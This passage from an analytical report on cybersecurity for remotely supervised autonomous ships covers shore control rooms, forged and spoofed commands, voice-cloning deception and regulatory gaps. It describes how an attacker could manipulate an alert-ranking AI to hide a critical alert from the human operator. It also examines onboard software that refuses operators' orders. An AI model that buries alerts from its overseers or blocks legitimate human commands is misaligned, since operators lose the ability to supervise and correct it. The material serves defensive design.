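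Software could also decide which alerts the operator sees first, or which operator gets them. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes an algorithm that divides tasks among several operators by how much each can handle. The proposal assumes that ships need a person only in extreme and very rare situations. Breakdowns may be that rare, but an attacker can create many such situations in one evening.

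Christensen and colleagues asked five experts to imagine that they were responsible for ten ferries, and had them try the override on one real vessel. The researchers used interviews about awareness, workload and trust to improve the design, but did not test whether anyone could supervise ten ferries. Experience on crewed ships also suggests some caution. *All hands on tech* (2026), an article in the Nautical Institute's *Seaways*, reports that systems meant to reduce workload sometimes increase it.

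Using AI to sort alerts also weakens the defence. The operator is there because the ship's AI might be deceived, but a second AI now controls what the operator sees. An attacker who can make this second AI rank the missing ferry below a low battery can bypass the human check without touching the operator's controls. The same attack may work on both systems if they were trained on similar data or use the same sensors.

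Designers can limit the damage by letting the software reorder alerts but never hide them. A few simple rules could also bypass the software, for example by always putting an unexplained radar echo close ahead at the top of the screen. Operators could also open some low-ranked alerts at random. These checks would show if the software often ranked alerts badly, but they are a poor way to find one important alert, since someone who opens five alerts out of 100 has only a 5 per cent chance of picking it.

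#### Drills

Unannounced drills would give operators practice for emergencies and a reason to keep checking during quiet hours. A trainer could add a simulated seventh ship to the operator's screen and let its position drift, or simulate two ships failing at once. The evidence for such drills is indirect. A briefing on cyberattacks made seafarers more vigilant in the Istanbul Strait simulation, and the people who missed the silent failure in the 2018 study had no special training. Nobody seems to have followed remote operators through months of such drills.

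The drills would need clear limits, because an operator who mistakes a real attack for an exercise will lose time. A colleague should cover the operator's real ships during a drill, since the operator may otherwise neglect them. If a centre recorded the results, it would soon know how often its operators notice a false position and how many ships they can handle when two fail at once.

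## The remote link and the control room as targets

The strongest objection to partial human control as a defence is that an impostor who obtains the remote operator's access can also override the ship from shore. With that access, an attacker can stop the container ship or steer it into the path of a ferry.

The objection is stronger when one control room can reach many ships. Suppose ten ships have separate access, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of breaking into each ship. Now suppose the ten ships share a control room, and the attacker has the same yearly chance of breaking into it.

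| Arrangement | Chance that at least one ship is affected | Chance that all ten are | Average number of ships affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate access | 9.6% | Almost zero | 0.1 |
| Shared control room | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The average number of ships affected is the same, but incidents involving the shared room are rarer and affect ten ships at once. Tugs that could cope with one runaway ship could not cope with ten. An owner can afford to protect one room better than ten ships, although attackers will also try harder to get into it. iTrust, SUTD (2023), the cybersecurity research centre behind the Singapore guidelines, left the control centre out of its risk calculations and assumed that it was high-risk because so much data and control pass through it.

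Without the override, a ship that sailed entirely by itself would still need a connection for software updates and new voyage plans, and an intruder could use that connection. But the override gives an intruder a quicker and more direct way to do harm, so it is worth having only if safeguards make it much harder for an attacker to use than for the operator.

### Remote access on the seized tankers

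Tankers that American forces seized for carrying oil in breach of sanctions provide some evidence that remote access is itself a hazard. The Insider's *“Shadow fleet” vessels found to have remote control and data deletion software*, which summarises a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story, reports that US Coast Guard cyber teams found the tankers' owners could interfere with shipboard systems through AnyDesk and TeamViewer, ordinary programs for controlling a computer from somewhere else. In at least one case, somebody deleted data remotely after the Americans had boarded. Some tankers also ran pirated software infected with malware on computers connected to navigation and other critical systems.

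According to RNT Foundation's *The Dangerous Tech Found Aboard ‘Dark-Fleet’ Tankers Captured by the U.S* (2026), the remote-control programs were there for unattended access, so someone ashore could connect without anyone aboard accepting the connection. The Coast Guard feared that an attacker could use such weaknesses to cause an explosion or an oil spill. Murray (2026) recounts in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* that Coast Guard teams took command of the tankers' digital systems to protect the people aboard.

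These ships had crews, and their owners were hiding from the authorities, so the cases are weak evidence of how well a certified control centre would protect its connections. Neither account describes an outsider using the programs to move a ship. But the deletion of data shows that a person ashore could act on a ship against the wishes of the people aboard.

An unmanned ship needs unattended remote access. *Rec. No. 163* (2018), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), advises that a responsible person aboard should start and confirm every remote connection and be able to end it at any time. On a ship with nobody aboard, these tasks will go undone unless software does them.

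### Forged orders, false pictures and false voices

An attacker can send forged operator commands through the human channel without breaking any encryption. An intruder who has the operator's login or control of the operator's computer can send the container ship a new heading just as the operator would.

An intruder can also falsify what the operator sees, so that a genuine operator gives a harmful order. This can be done aboard the ship, on the link or in the control room. The control room may be the most attractive target, because one computer may feed the displays for all ten ships. If a falsified display shows the container ship too close to the southern shore, the operator will turn it north, towards the real rocks, and checking who sent the order will reveal nothing wrong.

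The attacker can also deceive the operator directly. A caller who sounds like the master could say that the radar is faulty and the ship must turn right at once. AI tools can imitate a voice from a short recording and answer the operator's questions during the call. An attacker could also imitate the operator and ask the company's computer staff to reset a password. Marine VHF radio is even easier to abuse, since it usually lacks strong encryption or any way to authenticate the speaker (iTrust, SUTD). Anyone with a transmitter could claim to be the ferry's captain and promise to pass behind.

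People fall for much simpler tricks. According to Murray, Coast Guard teams that test maritime organisations' defences got in with a basic phishing message 53 per cent of the time in 2025. In a real attack, a scammer posed by email as a shipping company's chief executive and stole nearly $50,000 with a fake invoice. Murray does not say that the scammer used AI. These cases concern office networks and money. An operator might well be more careful with a ship than an accountant is with an invoice, but may also have only a minute to decide.

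The best protection against a faked voice is for the operator to hang up and call back on a number the centre already holds, which costs little. If a caller claims to be from the traffic service, the operator should likewise call the service rather than rely on that call.

### What each safeguard stops and misses

#### Signed commands

With a digital signature, the operator's station uses a secret key to calculate a code from each order, and the ship checks the code with a matching public key. If someone on the link changes "steer 290 degrees" to "steer 340 degrees", the code no longer matches and the ship rejects the order. Each order also carries a number higher than the last, so the ship rejects a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

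Signing each order with a cryptographic key prevents forgery by an outsider who can reach only the link, but not by an intruder at the operator's station, because the station will sign the intruder's orders too. The operator could keep the key on a separate device and touch the device to approve each order, but an intruder could still make the station display one order while sending another to be signed.

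Multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password, makes a stolen password much less useful. Coast Guard teams cracked 4,605 passwords during their 2025 missions. Only 28 belonged to privileged or service accounts, but an attacker may need just one account with wide powers. Programs use service accounts to log in to each other, often with no person present to supply a second factor. Multi-factor login also does not stop an intruder who takes over the station after the operator has logged in.

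#### Separate networks

If the office and the control stations are on separate networks, opening a fraudulent email in the accounts department should not give an attacker access to the ship's steering. iTrust, SUTD recommends separate zones for operations, office computers and operational technology, with firewalls that allow only necessary traffic between them.

No control room can be completely separate, though. Updates have to come in, suppliers connect to maintain their equipment, and someone eventually plugs in a USB drive. An attacker can use any of these routes, so the owner also needs software to detect intruders. Coast Guard teams ran seven missions against networks with AI defences. Poorly configured systems detected nothing, but one properly configured system detected a simulated attack in 30 seconds, during which a ship at 12 knots would travel 185 metres.

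#### A second independent link

A second link keeps the ship in contact during jamming and lets the centre compare the data arriving by each route. If the satellite link shows the rudder amidships and the mobile network shows it 20 degrees to the left, somebody has probably tampered with one of the links.

The comparison fails if the intruder alters the data before the two routes divide. A compromised computer aboard will send the same false rudder angle over both. The second link also gives attackers another way into the ship's systems, with its own equipment, keys and updates to maintain. A backup terminal that nobody has updated for two years could easily be the weakest part of the system.

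#### A short list of emergency commands

Designers could give the ship a separate receiver that accepts only a few orders, such as slowing to six knots, going to a waiting area, holding position there, or ignoring the main control room. The receiver would connect to the engine and rudder without going through the navigation software. An intruder who got into this channel could delay the ship but not steer it at a ferry.

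The channel offers little protection against a criminal who wants the ship to stop, and can even help one. It also cannot carry an order that its designers did not think of. For example, none of these commands could move the container ship 200 metres to clear the way for a lifeboat. The order to ignore the control room is probably the most valuable, but only if the people who can send it work outside that room.

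#### Two-person approval

If two operators have to approve an order, an attacker needs to deceive or impersonate both. Suppose the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving either one. If they judge independently, the chance of deceiving both is:

*0.1 × 0.1 = 1%*

But if the second operator goes along with the first nine times out of ten, it is:

*0.1 × 0.9 = 9%*

Two operators who rely on the same source of information are hardly better than one, so the second needs a different source, such as the traffic service's radar, and preferably a different room.

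Two-person approval also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds, the container ship will travel another 185 metres. A centre with one person on watch at night may not have a second person to ask. Two-person approval suits orders that can wait, such as changing the voyage plan, installing an update or giving control to another centre, but one person should be able to slow the ship alone.

### A ship that can refuse

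None of these safeguards reliably catches a harmful order from a genuine operator acting on false information, but a check aboard the ship might. A program separate from the navigation software could compare each order with the radar, the depth of the water and the chart, and block any that would cause a collision or grounding. If someone ordered the container ship to turn towards a ferry 500 metres away, the program would block the order, whoever had signed it.

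But a ship that can refuse false orders can also refuse genuine ones. Suppose an attacker sends false satellite signals that place the container ship close to the southern shore when it is really close to the northern one. The operator sees the northern rocks on camera and orders a turn to the left, away from them. On the ship's chart, that turn leads straight onto the southern shore, so the ship's safety check rejects the order and the ship carries on towards the real rocks.

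Even with accurate sensors, a program that checks orders for danger may reject the ones that matter most. An operator might run a sinking ship onto a beach to save it, or steer into a sandbank to avoid hitting a crowded ferry. A program designed to prevent groundings would reject both orders. An intruder who gets into the checking program could also make the ship refuse every order from shore, ending human control.

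The MASS Code calls for an override that lets a person take control immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a ship designed to challenge remote commands. But the Code also says that action to avoid a collision or grounding should not create another intolerable risk, whether the ship is navigated remotely or autonomously, and this could justify such a design. The Code does not specify which provision takes priority when they conflict.

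Designers can reduce the conflict by basing refusals on radar and a depth sounder, which do not need satellites. The ship could also display its reason for refusing an order and request confirmation, although it would travel 62 metres in ten seconds of waiting, and a deceived operator will probably confirm. Alternatively, two people together could override the refusal, but an attacker with both their logins could do the same.

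A narrow power of refusal seems best. The ship could refuse orders that almost never have a good purpose, such as speeding up towards a radar echo close ahead, and let two people overrule it. It should not refuse an order to slow down just because it is unexpected. This would let some bad orders through, but a ship that often refuses good ones loses much of the benefit of a supervisor. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a check would make either mistake at sea.

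### What the guidelines and rules cover

#### The Singapore guidelines

The guidelines cover ships that people control from shore with nobody aboard. They examine four systems: the shore control centre, the communication system, the autonomous ship controller and the autonomous navigation system. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) posted its current copy in May 2026, but the text dates from 2023, and SUTD published a peer-reviewed version in 2024, so the advice predates the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks.

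iTrust, SUTD identifies seven kinds of risk to the control centre. The table gives some of the measures it recommends for each.

| Risk | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Identity cards combined with biometrics, multi-factor login and controls around the building |
| Insiders | Background checks, cameras and access limited by role |
| Tampering with data | Encryption, and comparison of data from separate links |
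| Network weaknesses | Separate zones, firewalls and continuous monitoring |
| Compromised suppliers | Outside certification, and checks of seals and digital fingerprints before installation |
| Malware | Prompt updates, scans of USB devices and a ban on personal devices |
| Deception of staff | Training, simulated phishing and less public information about staff |

Most of this is sensible protection for any important office, but it does much more to keep intruders out than to limit what they can do once inside. The 26-item checklist for the centre includes neither two-person approval nor a restricted set of emergency commands. One item calls for staff to verify a person's identity before disclosing sensitive information. A centre would benefit from making the same check before obeying instructions, because the caller posing as the master does not ask for information.

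The recommendations for the communication system include end-to-end encryption, signed commands, guaranteed capacity for control messages, and radios that hop between frequencies to resist jamming. Satellite terminals need regular updates, and the ship's automation should flag incoming data that look physically impossible. This check could catch a sudden jump in position, but probably not a slow drift.

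The guidelines "strongly advise" the measures for the control centre but only "recommend" those for satellite and mobile links, which they class as medium-risk. This ranking deserves some caution because it partly reflects how many kinds of attack the catalogues list for each component. The researchers broke the ship into components and calculated more than 5,000 risk values from the likelihood, impact and detectability of attacks. Radar was classed as high-risk because it had 604 low risks, just over a threshold of 600. The satellite router had 123 low risks and none higher. Every remote order still has to cross the link, so an owner should not put off protecting it because of the ranking.

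#### Testing the whole chain

Scoring components one at a time can also miss an attack that passes through several of them. In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, Walter, Vineetha Harish, Christison and Tam of the Plymouth group propose assessing the control centre, the vessel and its AI together. They combined the results of their penetration tests into one case study of what an attacker could do.

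For the container ship, such an assessment might trace an intruder from a stolen password at the centre to the software that detects ferries. The security staff and the AI's developers might each consider their own part acceptable and never notice that one leads to the other. A combined case study can reveal such a route and suggest where to block it, but it does not show how likely anyone is to use it.

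#### The control room under the MASS Code

The Code's provisions on the centre's security came partly from a proposal by Canada, Indonesia, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the classification societies. IACS's *Proposed amendments to chapter 22 (Special measures to enhance maritime security)* (2025) sets out their plan to extend the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code, the existing rules on maritime security, to remote operators and their centres, and the final text does this. Operators who take over duties from a crew should also take part in security drills.

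IMO wants the ship's security plan to provide for early detection of an intruder who compromises the centre, and for a separate mechanism that safely cuts off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state or accept control from another location, which may be aboard. It should reconnect to the centre only after someone has confirmed the centre is secure. These provisions are in the part of the Code that applies to every ship, but a flag state can waive the connectivity chapter, which calls for authenticated data.

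The cut-off addresses the fear that one break-in could give an attacker control of a whole fleet, but it is hard to decide who should operate it. It cannot depend on computers or staff that the intruder may control, so it has to be aboard the ship or at another site, which would also need protection. An attacker could also fake a break-in to trigger the cut-off, which might send all ten ships into their fallback states at once. Owners could limit this by giving the ships different fallback plans and setting up a second centre that can take them over a few at a time.

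Responsibility for cybersecurity is less clear. Shahbakhsh (2025), in *Autonomous Shipping’s Achilles Heel*, criticised an earlier draft of the Code for treating cybersecurity as an "add-on" and for making the master responsible for safe operation without saying who was responsible for cybersecurity. Masters do not need advanced knowledge of cybersecurity to qualify, so Shahbakhsh suggested that a technical lead might share the responsibility. The security chapter in the adopted Code is fuller but still does not assign cybersecurity to a named role. During a break-in, the master may therefore have to rely on advice from someone whose authority is undefined when deciding whether to cut off the centre.

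#### UR E26 and UR E27

The classification societies have their own minimum cyber requirements. IACS's *UR E26* (2023) covers the ship as a whole and applies to ships within its scope with building contracts signed on or after 1 July 2024. For other ships it is optional guidance. IACS's *UR E27* (2023) covers individual systems and equipment aboard. A society may accept another standard for navigation and radio equipment, provided the ship meets E26.

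The American Bureau of Shipping's *Regulatory News* lists control of remote access, network isolation and a fallback to a "minimal risk condition" among E26's requirements. All three would help against an intruder in the control room. It also lists local, independent or manual operation, which an unmanned ship could provide only through a separate automatic system or other independent means of control.

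Because E26 applies according to contract date, an owner who converts a ship built in 2015 to remote operation would not automatically have to meet it, even though the ship's old equipment was never designed to accept commands from shore.

The control room is a larger gap, because both sets of requirements cover ships and what is aboard them. The MASS Code refers to them in a footnote about computer systems on ships and in remote operations centres, but a flag state must still work out how to apply a shipbuilding standard to a control room on shore. IMO may eventually offer something more suitable. According to MaritimEducation's *IMO MSC 111 Explained*, IMO's safety committee has approved a plan for a separate maritime cyber code by 2028, which will also be voluntary.
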